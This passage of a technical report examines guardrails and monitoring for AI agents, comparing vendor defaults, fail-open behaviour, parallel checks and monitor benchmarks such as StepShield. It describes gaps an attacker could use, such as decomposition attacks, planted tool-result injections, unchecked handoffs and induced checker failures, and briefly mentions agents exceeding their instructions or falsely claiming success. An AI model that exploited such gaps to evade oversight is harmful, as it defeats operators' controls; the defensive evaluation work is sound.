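AWS later clarified what its advertised 99% measures, but it gave no dataset or number of excluded cases, so nobody can reproduce the figure. AWS also doesn't connect the figure to the soundness result in the paper, so the paper can't serve as evidence for the advertised claim.

The soundness result comes from the developer's own test, which found that the check rarely certified a bad answer on one edited dataset but failed to certify about 85% of the correct ones. The later version lists an AWS affiliation for all but one author, although the paper declares no competing interests. The edited dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the exact test, but they could build a similar one because both ConditionalQA and AWS's service are available.

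Evidence from customers is mostly about time saved. AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) reports that Amazon Logistics cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes and the carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to under a minute. Neither figure measures how many wrong answers the check certified or how many correct ones it failed to certify.

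## When a check runs, and what happens when it triggers or breaks

Even a correct verdict can't prevent harm if it arrives after the agent has sent a harmful email, or if the application ignores it. A check can also crash without returning a verdict. Developers control most of this behavior through settings, and the defaults differ between products, even between two packages from OpenAI.

### Parallel and blocking execution

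In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an input guardrail receives the same message as the agent. By default, the two run in parallel, and the SDK cancels the agent if the guardrail finds a violation. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by then. Developers can instead choose blocking execution, in which the guardrail finishes before the agent starts.

Suppose a customer asks the kettle shop's agent to email them the record for order 4418, which belongs to a neighbour. With illustrative times, a parallel run could go like this:

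| Time | Agent | Input guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | First model call starts | Check starts |
| 1.5 s | Model requests the record for order 4418 | Still running |
| 1.7 s | Record enters the prompt; second model call starts | Still running |
| 3.2 s | Model requests the email, and the email service sends it | Still running |
| 3.5 s | Confirmation arrives; third model call starts | Still running |
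| 4.0 s | Toolkit halts the run | Verdict: violation |

The customer sees a refusal in the chat window but also finds the neighbour's home address in their inbox. Under blocking execution, the guardrail would have returned the same result at 4.0 seconds, and the agent would never have started.

Blocking makes harmless requests slower. If the third model call takes 1.5 seconds, an ordinary customer waits 5 seconds for a reply under parallel execution and 9 seconds under blocking. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel execution when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

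A classifier as fast as Airbnb's, which takes under 100 milliseconds, would finish long before the first tool call, but making the agent wait for it would barely delay the customer. GuardrailAgent, which takes 6.8 seconds on average, would still be running after the agent had finished. Parallel execution therefore saves the most time with slow checks, but these also give the agent the most time to act before they trigger. A shop that wants the speed could keep the input check parallel and add a separate check on the email tool that runs before every email is sent.

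Whether tools still run after a guardrail triggers can also depend on the installed version. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, from spring 2026, list a fix that stops tools from running in streamed runs after an input guardrail has reported a violation, so earlier versions could apparently let tools run even when the guardrail reported the violation in time.

OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate package of ready-made checks, uses different names for the same choice. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Python, "preflight" checks run before the model call and "input" checks run alongside it. A developer who wants a check to finish before the model call starts therefore has to list it under "preflight", even though it checks the user's input.

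### Streamed replies

Output guardrails in the Agents SDK always run after the agent finishes, so they have no setting to run in parallel with it. But an application that streams a reply has a similar choice of whether to show the text before or after checking it.

By default, Bedrock checks each chunk before sending it. In its asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. If the agent's reply contained an insult, the customer could read it before Bedrock blocked the rest. Bedrock doesn't support masking in this mode, so if a shop switched to it for speed, email addresses and account numbers would no longer be masked.

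A gateway between the application and the model can add its own delay. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a setting for how many tokens (short pieces of text) the gateway collects before sending them to Bedrock for checking. If it collects 50 at a time instead of 10, it calls the guardrail less often but takes longer to detect a violation.

### Guardrails in a chain of agents

Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. A reception agent reads each message and hands refund requests to a refunds agent. If the developer attaches an input guardrail against refund fraud to the refunds agent, the guardrail never runs, because the toolkit runs input guardrails only on the first agent.

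The toolkit runs only the output guardrails attached to the agent that answers the customer, and that agent can change from one conversation to the next. The reception agent might answer a question about opening hours itself, while the refunds agent answers a complaint. The shop therefore needs an output guardrail on each agent that could finish a conversation.

Handoffs between agents are also unprotected. According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of its guardrail guide, tool guardrails don't apply to handoffs, although handoffs are presented to the model as something like function calls. If the reception agent passed on a false statement that a manager had approved the refund, no guardrail would check it during the handoff.

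OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. For example, a guardrail on a refund function runs no matter which agent calls the function. Approval requests also work at any depth, so a refund tool that requires approval pauses the run even after a handoff.

### What happens after a violation

**Halting the run.** When an input or output guardrail in the Agents SDK triggers its tripwire, the toolkit raises an exception (an error that interrupts the program) and stops the run. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes the same default for the Guardrails library. The application has to catch the exception and select a message for the customer. It should also check which tools ran before the halt, since the shop may need to warn the neighbour about the email.

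A tool guardrail can skip a single call and return a message to the model, which then continues. This is the default for tool violations in the Python version of the Guardrails library, and it means the agent can explain the problem to the customer. The developer can change a setting to halt the run instead.

Rejection suits mistakes such as a refund request with the wrong order number, because the model can correct the number and try again. LeanGuard's agents completed slightly more tasks when told why a call had failed. Halting is safer if the agent may be following a planted instruction, because it could otherwise try another way to get the same result. If the tool has already run, rejection only replaces the result that the model reads.

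OpenAI's sample code for human approval prints the name of the pending tool and then approves the call automatically, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have an approval step that approves every call. Arcjet, which sells checks for agents, says in *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* that an approval setting only holds a call for a person to review and is not a policy.

**Blocking or masking content.** AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions: block, mask and detect. Blocking replaces the text with a preset message. Masking is available only for sensitive information. When a Bedrock guardrail intervenes in a Strands agent, the result's stop reason is "guardrail_intervened". An application that doesn't check the stop reason could treat the preset message as an ordinary answer.

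**Overwriting the history.** A chat application usually sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. If a customer swears once and the blocked message stays in the history, the guardrail may also block their later, polite questions. For this reason, Strands Agents overwrites the user's blocked message by default when a Bedrock guardrail triggers. Its TypeScript version replaces the message with "[User input redacted.]". Strands Agents can also overwrite the model's blocked output, but this is off by default.

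OpenAI instead recommends that the application add a message to the history only after it passes the guardrails. With either method, a team that wants to investigate blocked messages has to keep copies elsewhere.

Some guardrails can report what they find without blocking the text. Bedrock's detect mode records what the guardrail would have caught and lets the text through. In the Guardrails library, the developer can suppress tripwires and read the results in code. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a similar option from June 2026 that lets the application receive moderation scores for the prompt and the answer along with the answer.

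Reporting is useful before launch because the shop can count false alarms without turning customers away. In AWS's example, a violence filter set to high strength detects violence with low confidence. High strength would block that text, so a developer who found many such detections in harmless messages could lower the strength before turning on blocking. If someone forgets to turn blocking on, the guardrail will keep recording violations without stopping them.

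### When the check itself breaks

A check can break because its service is down, it takes too long, or a developer has misspelled the name of the model it uses. When this happens, a system that fails open lets the content through, while one that fails closed blocks it.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a check can't run, the library reports that no tripwire was triggered and the application continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", which is confusing because engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a device that moves to a safe state when it breaks. The stricter option, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an exception instead. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for TypeScript describes the same default and names.

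OpenAI specifies that if the hallucination check's model returns a malformed answer, the check should return a "safe default" of not flagged, with a confidence of 0.0 and an error message in a separate field. Fail-Secure Mode may not help, because the check returns an ordinary result instead of raising an error. An application that reads only the flag can't distinguish a reply that passed from one that wasn't checked. A missing document store does cause an error, but in the library's default mode the reply would probably still go out.

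In the Agents SDK, by contrast, an error inside a guardrail function reaches the calling program as an exception and doesn't count as a pass, as code contributor adityasingh2400 (2026) shows in *fix(run): cancel sibling guardrail tasks when one raises*. A developer can still undo this protection by accident. OpenAI's sample guardrail raises the tripwire only if the checking model's answer is exactly "true", so a missing answer counts as no violation. The sample code for report-only checks in Strands catches any error and prints a message. This is harmless while the check only reports, but if a developer added blocking without changing the error handling, the guardrail would fail open.

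#### Availability against protection

The case for failing open is that customers can still use the service during an outage. Suppose 1% of the shop's 10,000 messages are harmful, the input guardrail has a recall of 90%, and random outages affect 1% of messages. The guardrail misses about 10 harmful messages even when it is working. Failing open raises that to about 11. Failing closed would stop the extra harmful message but also block about 99 harmless messages.

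That calculation assumes that failures are brief and random. If a misspelled model name disables the check, all 100 harmful messages get through, and the shop may conclude from the lack of alerts that nothing is wrong. An attacker may also be able to cause the failure, for example by writing a message that makes the checking model return a malformed answer. The unchecked messages would then be mostly harmful.

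The harm one mistake could do matters too. For authorised cybersecurity work, in which an agent may attack systems whose owners have agreed to testing, OpenAI's guide from November 2026 advises developers to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". The reviewer should compare each proposed action with the written scope of the job, including the target, the arguments and the permitted dates. An agent that proceeds without review might attack a company that never agreed to the test. OpenAI adds that applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit the automatic review in Codex, so developers have to build this step themselves.

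Some gateways let the operator choose what happens when the check fails. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* advises setting "fail_open" to false when strict enforcement matters more than availability. The gateway then blocks a request if Bedrock fails or exceeds a time limit (two seconds in the example). WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* describes an optional mode that lets requests and responses skip the check when Bedrock is unavailable.

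A check that exceeds its time limit counts as a failed check. In OpenAI's test of its hallucination check, the slowest 5% of checks with the default model took at least 43 seconds. If the shop set a 30-second limit, at least one check in twenty would time out. The shop would then withhold those replies, including the correct ones, if it failed closed, or send them unchecked if it failed open.

An agent can use different rules for different tasks. The shop could fail open for questions about limescale and fail closed for refunds and emails. During an outage, the agent could still answer those questions but couldn't send anybody's personal data.

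### Settings to look up before relying on a guardrail

The documentation for these defaults dates from between February and August 2026, and later versions may have changed them.

| Setting | Default | Documentation date |
|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK: input guardrail timing | Parallel with the agent | May 2026 |
| Guardrails library: response to a violation | Raises an exception | March 2026 |
| Guardrails library for Python: response to a tool violation | Rejects the call; agent continues | February 2026 |
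| Guardrails library: response to a broken check | Continues as if there were no violation | February 2026 |
| Bedrock: streamed replies | Checks each chunk before sending it | April 2026 |
| Strands with Bedrock: blocked user message | Overwrites it in the history | August 2026 |
| Strands with Bedrock: blocked model output | Does not overwrite it | May 2026 |
| Kong's Bedrock policy: what it checks | Input only | August 2026 |

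Each Bedrock content filter has separate settings for input and output. A deployer has to confirm that the filter is enabled on the intended side, that its action is "BLOCK" and not "NONE", and that its strength is above "NONE". A disabled evaluation doesn't appear in the response, so an empty result may mean nothing was checked. The deployer also needs to know the installed version of each package, the time limit on each check, and which agent or tool each guardrail is attached to.

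Checking a guardrail requires reading its code as well as its settings, because the mistake may be in the code. OpenAI's TypeScript guide includes a sample guardrail meant to block requests for maths homework. In the copies from March and May 2026, the condition is reversed, so the tripwire triggers when the message is *not* about homework. A shop that copied this sample would block ordinary customers and answer the homework questions. The condition in the Python sample is correct.

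A deployer can find most of these faults by sending the finished application a harmless message and a known violation, then resending the violation after deliberately misspelling the checking model's name. The tool log matters as much as the chat window, because the agent may already have sent an email by the time the customer sees a refusal.

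## Monitoring: what is recorded and reviewed

Most guardrails judge one message, tool call or reply at a time. Monitoring can cover a whole run, so it can reveal problems that every guardrail let through. It has five steps:

1. Record the run, including the messages, tool calls and tool results.
2. Score the run, or each step in it, using rules, a classifier or a language model.
3. Raise an alert if a score reaches a threshold.
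4. Review the alert to decide whether the problem is real.
5. Act, for example by cancelling a refund, warning a customer or fixing a guardrail.

If any step fails, the work done in the earlier steps is wasted. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. If nobody at the kettle shop is allowed to suspend the agent at night, a correct alert at midnight has no effect until morning.

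### What to record

Suppose a monitor raises an alert because the support agent emailed a stranger. To find out why the agent sent the email, a reviewer needs the web text and customer record it read, the arguments of each tool call, and the guardrails' verdicts. The shop, the email service and the guardrail vendor may each log part of this separately. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring.

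Gaps in the record can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language models that investigate security alerts by searching for related records. The models often dismissed real attacks when they had found no records. With five existing approaches, between 97 and 208 of 225 attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. With the paper's own system, only ten did, but those ten included four of the seven attacks it missed.

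A complete record also keeps the personal data that masking removed from the agent's replies. According to Rao and colleagues, the law may prevent a company from sharing such logs without consent, which limits who can review them.

### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

Suppose someone posing as a courier asks a shop's agent which streets have deliveries on Friday. In two more messages, they ask which of those parcels are worth more than $200 and which customers want their parcels left on the porch. Each question is routine for a courier, but a thief could use the answers together to find valuable parcels left outside. An input guardrail that checks each message separately would probably allow all three.

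In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful goals, each split into 3 to 13 requests. In one run, the agent drafts an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker.

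The researchers counted a monitor's first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completed the attacker's goal. In this run, that window was messages 25 to 68. They also tested prompt injections planted in tool results. The table shows results for one model, Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: well timed | Injection: caught | Injection: well timed |
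|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, rating the intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, rating the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |

Monitoring the whole conversation caught many more decomposition attacks. But the monitor that rated task intent barely distinguished injection attacks from harmless runs, presumably because the user in those attacks asks for nothing harmful. Rating the agent's actions worked against both kinds of attack.

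Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early, often on preparatory steps. But only 1 of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before any harmful content had appeared. Operators would be glad to stop an attack early, so the timing score probably understates how useful these monitors are.

Monitors also flag attacks that fail. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that rated its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of runs with most models. A shop may want to know about somebody who keeps trying, but reviewing these alerts takes time away from cases where the agent complied.

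The results come from artificial runs. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and the tool results in the decomposition runs, and the later part of each injection run. The main tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the monitor. The advantage of context also appears elsewhere. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors detected fewer malicious computer tasks than malicious prompts, probably because single low-level actions, such as clicks, give little sign of their purpose.

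### Live monitoring and later review

A live monitor runs while the agent works and can interrupt it. A later review can't stop an email the agent has already sent, but it can take more time and compare many runs. It might reveal, for example, that the same person posing as a courier contacted the shop five times.

An asynchronous monitor runs while the user carries on, and it can still interrupt whatever comes next. OpenAI sometimes uses Safety Reasoner, the internal model behind gpt-oss-safeguard, in this way. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), this keeps responses fast and still allows intervention if the model detects unsafe content.

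OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm. For images and videos from its Sora 2 model, Safety Reasoner instead checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

The agent may act before an asynchronous review finishes, as it may with a guardrail that runs in parallel, so asynchronous review suits a long chat better than an agent that sends emails. OpenAI's technical report doesn't state how long the review takes or how often it finishes in time to prevent harm.

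### GuardDuty findings

Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, turns guardrail detections into security findings that a company's security team can review. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* and AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, a detection becomes a finding as follows:

1. A Bedrock guardrail detects a prompt attack with high confidence.
2. Bedrock records the evaluation in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity.
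3. GuardDuty reads the record and creates a finding. The finding identifies the guardrail, whether it blocked the text, and the identity whose credentials called the model.

GuardDuty collects these records through its own channel, which the account owner can't modify, so a developer can't break the collection by misconfiguring a log. AWS advises the security team to review the prompt and the identity that submitted it. If the guardrail only reported the attack, AWS suggests setting it to block.

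The guardrail fields that AWS lists don't include the prompt, so the shop needs another record of what the customer wrote. If the shop's application calls the model under a single identity, every customer's attack will appear under that identity. The findings have a default severity of "Low", so a team that reads only high-severity findings would miss them.

GuardDuty can't create this kind of finding for an attack that the guardrail missed or detected with less than high confidence. Its other detection method, which doesn't depend on guardrails, learns each identity's normal use of models and reports unusual activity, such as calls from a new network address or unusually large amounts of text. This might reveal stolen credentials, but a support agent that emailed the wrong customer would look normal.

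GuardDuty's basic plan can also report that someone has removed a Bedrock guardrail or turned off logging of model calls. This is useful because a missing guardrail raises no alerts of its own. AWS's two guides specify all these findings in detail but give no error rates.

### How StepShield measures early detection

*StepShield*, a benchmark published in January 2026, measures whether a monitor flags an agent early enough for someone to intervene. It contains 9,429 runs of coding agents, based on 127 incident patterns. Language models generated the runs, and people with security experience reviewed them. Each rogue run has a label marking the step where the agent first goes beyond its instructions.

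The benchmark's main measure is the early intervention rate:

early intervention rate = rogue runs flagged at the first rogue step or within the next three / all rogue runs flagged

A flag before the first rogue step doesn't count as early, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The rate also leaves out rogue runs that the monitor never flagged. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that the monitor flagged in time.

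The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. One monitor was a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read each proposed step before it ran. Another used 847 text patterns.

| Measure | Language-model judge | Text patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| Early intervention rate | 89% | 23% |
| Share of all rogue runs flagged in time | 85% | 20% |
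| Precision at 8.1% prevalence | 60% | 9% |

The patterns' timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would give an early intervention rate of 24%. On average, they raised their first flag on harmless code, five steps before the violation. Their recall of 86% includes these accidental hits. Their precision was 9%, compared with 8.1% for flagging every run, so their flags barely help a reviewer find the runs with violations.

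The judge's 5.6% false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the same judge had a recall of 62% and a false positive rate of 36.4%, while the patterns had a false positive rate of 18.6%.

*StepShield* attributes the difference to the larger set's clean runs, which came from the same templates the researchers used to develop the patterns. That could explain why the patterns did better, but it is less clear why those templates would make the runs harder for a general-purpose language model.

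Longer runs were also harder to monitor. On the larger set, the judge's early intervention rate was 71% for runs of 3 to 8 steps and 47% for runs of 15 to 20 steps. The benchmark's longest runs have 20 steps, while a real coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls.

### The daily review load

Violations may be much rarer than 8.1% in a shop. Suppose its agent completes 10,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them, or 10, are real violations. Using the judge's rates from the main test:

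- real alerts: 10 × 95.4% = 9.5
- false alerts: 9,990 × 5.6% = 559

The shop gets about 569 alerts a day, and fewer than 10 of them are real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 47 hours, a full day's work for six people. The table repeats the calculation for other results in *StepShield*, including a judge that uses OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Hours of review |
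|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini judge, main test | 99 | 8.8 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge, main test | 569 | 9.5 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge, larger set | 3,643 | 6.2 | 304 |
| Text patterns, main test | 7,781 | 8.6 | 648 |

The o4-mini judge's false positive rate of 0.9% comes from a single false alarm in 108 clean runs, so the judge may be less manageable than it looks. That is too few runs to rule out a true rate of 5%, which would give the shop about 500 false alerts a day.

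Scoring 10,000 runs a day with the GPT-4.1-mini judge costs about $38, based on the paper's price of $0.30 per 1,000 steps and its average of 12.7 steps per run. Most of the expense is paying people to read the alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

If the shop can review only 100 of the 569 alerts and picks them at random, it will find on average about 1.7 of the day's 10 violations, or 17%, even though the judge's recall is 95%.

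### Choosing which alerts to read

Reading the highest-scoring alerts first may not help reviewers find real violations. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that real violations often don't score higher than false alarms. Of the 510 alarms it examined from three safety monitors, 239 were false. The 104 alarms that the monitors scored as least risky included 50 false ones, and a random selection of the same size would have included about 49.

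The researchers trained a new ranking method on a small number of runs known to be safe. Of the 104 alarms it ranked least risky, 65 were false, a clear improvement. But the other 39 were real violations, so an organization couldn't dismiss that group without reviewing it. They propose using the method only to order alarms for human review.

Another option is to have a language model close false alarms before anyone reads them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on alerts about cyberattacks. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which it received evidence that included an attack. At the same rates, the shop's 569 alerts would shrink to about 60, but a person would see only five or six of the day's ten violations.

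A detector built for one specific problem can make better use of reviewers' time. Advani's classifier for false claims of success found 51% of them when it flagged 5% of conversations, while the best language-model judge found 6%. The classifier took about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for the judge, so a shop could run it on every conversation, though it would not catch the false courier.

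### What operators seldom publish

Operators rarely publish how many alerts their staff review, how quickly they review them or how many violations the monitor misses. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) is a rare report from live use. It describes a program that checked a production agent for silent failures every morning at 06:30. The program raised no alerts in 12 days, so its precision is undefined, and people found no failures that it had missed. It therefore raised no false alarms, but the 12 days don't show whether it can detect a real failure. Before the program existed, people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice such failures. The daily check would limit that to 24 hours for any failure the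 program catches.

Missed violations are hard to measure, even for an operator who tries. At the judge's rates, the shop's monitor would miss about one violation every two days, among the roughly 19,000 runs it left unflagged in that time. A reviewer who read 100 unflagged runs a day would find a missed violation about once every 200 days. Even if the monitor missed half of all violations, the reviewer would find one only about every 19 days.

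The shop could get an answer much sooner by planting known violations. It could add 50 staged runs a month, including some like the false courier's, without telling the reviewers which runs are staged. It could then count how many raised an alert, how many a reviewer recognised, and how long each took. The result would still depend on how closely the staged violations resemble real ones.

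## How vendors document guardrails, and what outside reviewers found missing

A team can test a guardrail with planted violations only after installing it, so the team must choose one based on what vendors publish. A single product may have several kinds of documents, each written for a different reader.

| Document | What it usually contains | Usual grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | Benefits, customer stories and headline figures | Bare figure |
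| Developer guide | What a check reads, how to turn it on, and some of its limits | Documented behaviour |
| API reference | The exact name and permitted values of each setting | Documented behaviour |
| System card | The developer's safety tests of a model or an agent | Developer measurement |
| Research paper | A method, a dataset and results | Developer measurement, or outside measurement if the researchers have no stake in the product |

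Some documents provide more evidence. For example, OpenAI's guide to its hallucination check includes a benchmark and describes the data, so it counts as developer measurement. Field evidence is rare in all five kinds. Anthropic's analysis of real Claude Code sessions is one of the few examples.

An API reference is the most exact of the five, but it can still mislead. AWS's reference requires an output strength for the prompt-attack filter, even though the filter probably checks only input. A developer who read nothing else might therefore assume that the filter screens web pages for hidden instructions.

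A system card may cover only the model, even when the product is an agent with access to customer records. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues found only four agents with their own system cards: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper puts the number at two.) They warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and policies. For example, a model that refuses harmful questions in a chat test might still email a customer's record to the wrong person.

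### AWS's product page and its developer guide

AWS's product page *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises that the content filters help block up to 88% of harmful text and images. It gives no dataset, method or false positive rate for this figure.

Suppose the filters caught 88 of the 100 harmful messages among the kettle shop's 10,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, they would also flag 99 harmless messages, and 47% of the alerts would be correct. With a rate of 10%, they would flag 990 harmless ones, and only 8% of the alerts would be correct. AWS's figure is compatible with either rate and, because of the words "up to", with a recall far below 88%.

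AWS also promises "provably truthful responses" from Automated Reasoning checks on the product page. But it warns in its developer guide that the translation into logic may contain errors, so a false answer can pass the check. A manager who read only the product page might let the agent answer questions about parental leave without review.

The two documents also differ on content filters. According to the product page, the filters automatically evaluate both the user's input and the model's response, but in the guides, what a filter checks depends on its settings and on how the application tags the text. Where they conflict, the guides are the better source because a developer can test what they specify.

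### Six vendors compared

The table covers one product or group of products from each vendor. Google's column describes its Gemini agents, as Staufer and colleagues recorded them, rather than a guardrail that developers can add to their own agents. A dash means only that the table doesn't compare the item; the vendor may still publish information about it.

| | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Anthropic | NVIDIA |
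|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Agents SDK and Guardrails library | Bedrock Guardrails | Foundry | Gemini agents | Auto mode in Claude Code | NeMo Guardrails |
| Points of inspection | User input, function tools, final answer | Prompts and responses; tool traffic through extra calls | User input, tool call, tool response, final answer | – | Actions that might otherwise need human approval | User input, dialogue and answers, among others |
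| Notable default | SDK's input check runs alongside the agent | Grounding check uses the Classic tier | – | – | Auto mode is on | A prompted language model checks facts |
| If the check breaks | Library lets content through; SDK raises an error | Some gateways let the operator choose | – | – | – | Tests report model errors separately |
| Published error rates | For the hallucination check and gpt-oss-safeguard | "Up to" figures; a paper on Automated Reasoning | – | – | 11% of cases not prevented | For several kinds of check |
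| Data behind them | 300 statements about 15 company filings; ToxicChat | None for the "up to" figures; an edited public dataset for the paper | – | – | – | Public datasets and hand-picked questions |
| Date | Guides from February to May 2026 | Guides from April to August 2026; product page undated | – | December 2025 | August 2026 | Results from June 2023 to March 2024 |
| System card for an agent | ChatGPT Agent, Codex | Not in the Index | None found | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Code | Not in the Index |
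| A stated limit | Tool guardrails skip hosted tools and handoffs | Automated Reasoning works only in US English | Tool checks are preview features | – | – | Results are preliminary |

OpenAI has the clearest documentation of what happens when a check breaks, although its two packages handle this in opposite ways. Amazon's guides describe many settings in detail but give no error rates for the filters those settings control. NVIDIA publishes error rates, but they are more than two years old. For most of these checks, a buyer will not find both current documentation and current error rates.

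Outside researchers have supplied some of the missing information about related products. Larson and Leach tested personal-data detectors, including one from Google and one from Microsoft, but their results don't show how well either company's agents resist a planted instruction.

### NVIDIA's results on older models

NVIDIA's documentation is unusually easy to assess because it gives datasets, sample sizes and test dates. NVIDIA ran the tests between June 2023 and March 2024 on models such as gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since retired. It calls the results preliminary and promises to test its input check again with other instructions, but the page has no dated results after March 2024.

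Readers can also use the counts to catch mistakes. NVIDIA says that 552 of 1,680 test messages, or 31.1%, are harmful, but 552 would be 32.9%. The accuracy, precision and recall it reports fit 522 much better, so 552 is probably a typing error.

Many of NVIDIA's checks work by prompting a language model, so their error rates change with the model. Old test results are therefore less reliable for these checks than for text patterns, which behave the same way every year. For example, NeMo Guardrails can steer a conversation by matching each user message to a listed intent, such as reporting a lost bank card. In one NVIDIA test on 226 small-talk messages, text-davinci-003 identified the intent 89% of the time, while the newer gpt-3.5-turbo did so 44% of the time. On 231 banking messages, the figures were 77% and 38%.

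Part of the gap arose because the newer model often described an intent in words that didn't match the list. When NVIDIA accepted close matches, the model's scores rose to 56% and 73%. A company that upgraded its model without retesting could therefore have made its guardrail worse. A 2026 model would probably score higher than these old ones with the same instructions, but that isn't certain.

NVIDIA's test of fact-checking used 100 questions, each with a source passage, a correct answer and an incorrect answer created for the test. Most of the methods ask a general language model whether the passage supports the answer, while AlignScore is a smaller model trained to make that comparison. The last column shows each method's precision, calculated for a shop where 5% of answers are false.

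| Method | False answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Overall accuracy | Precision at 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 69% | 8% | 80.5% | 31% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 89% | 24% | 82.5% | 16% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% | 30% | 81.5% | 14% |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 93% | 8% | 92.5% | 38% |
| AlignScore, base | 88% | 19% | 84.5% | 20% |
| AlignScore, large | 90% | 13% | 88.5% | 27% |

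The three OpenAI models have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. One misses 31 of 100 false answers, while another flags 30 of 100 correct ones. With only 100 answers in each group, the difference between 88% and 93% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 69% and 93% could not. The false answers were also written for the test, and Chen and colleagues found that detectors do worse on natural errors.

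AlignScore took 23 or 46 milliseconds per fact, compared with 189 to 705 for the language models. This overstates AlignScore's speed advantage, because NVIDIA ran it in memory with no network delay. Still, this small trained model came close to the best language model in accuracy, so a team that needs fast replies would have reason to test one like it.

Another result shows why documentation has to state what happens when a check breaks. NVIDIA asked gemini-1.0-pro to screen 100 harmful prompts. The model blocked 63, and the service returned an error on another 36. An application that fails closed, blocking prompts when the check returns an error, would stop 99 of the 100, while one that fails open, allowing those prompts, would let 37 through. A single recall figure would hide this difference. NVIDIA reports the errors separately because it considers it debatable whether they count as successful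 moderation.

NVIDIA gives no false positive rate for its hallucination check, which asks the model the same question several times and looks for answers that disagree. NVIDIA tested the check mainly on questions with a false premise, such as "What is the capital of the moon?", and reports no results for ordinary questions. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo recognised 65% of the questions as unanswerable. Adding the check raised the share intercepted to 90%.

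### Tools for measuring a guardrail yourself

NVIDIA and OpenAI both offer software that developers can use to measure guardrails on their own data, which partly makes up for old or missing figures. With OpenAI's tool, a developer writes a file of test messages and marks which guardrails each one should trigger. The tool then calculates precision, recall and F1, and can also compare several models.

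The default sample sizes in NVIDIA's and OpenAI's evaluation tools suit a quick trial better than a purchasing decision. NVIDIA's commands for fact-checking, moderation and hallucination tests use 50 samples by default. A check that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless messages could still wrongly flag about 6% of harmless messages overall. OpenAI's tool measures delay over 25 requests by default, which is too few to estimate how long the slowest 5% take.

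By default, OpenAI's tool also passes the whole conversation to a check at once. The result may show that the check recognises a jailbreak spread over six messages, but not whether it would have flagged the attack at the third message or the sixth. An option that evaluates the conversation turn by turn can show when the check flags the attack.

OpenAI recommends evaluating one stage at a time, so the shop would still need to test the finished application separately, as it would with NVIDIA's tools.

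### What the AI Agent Index counted

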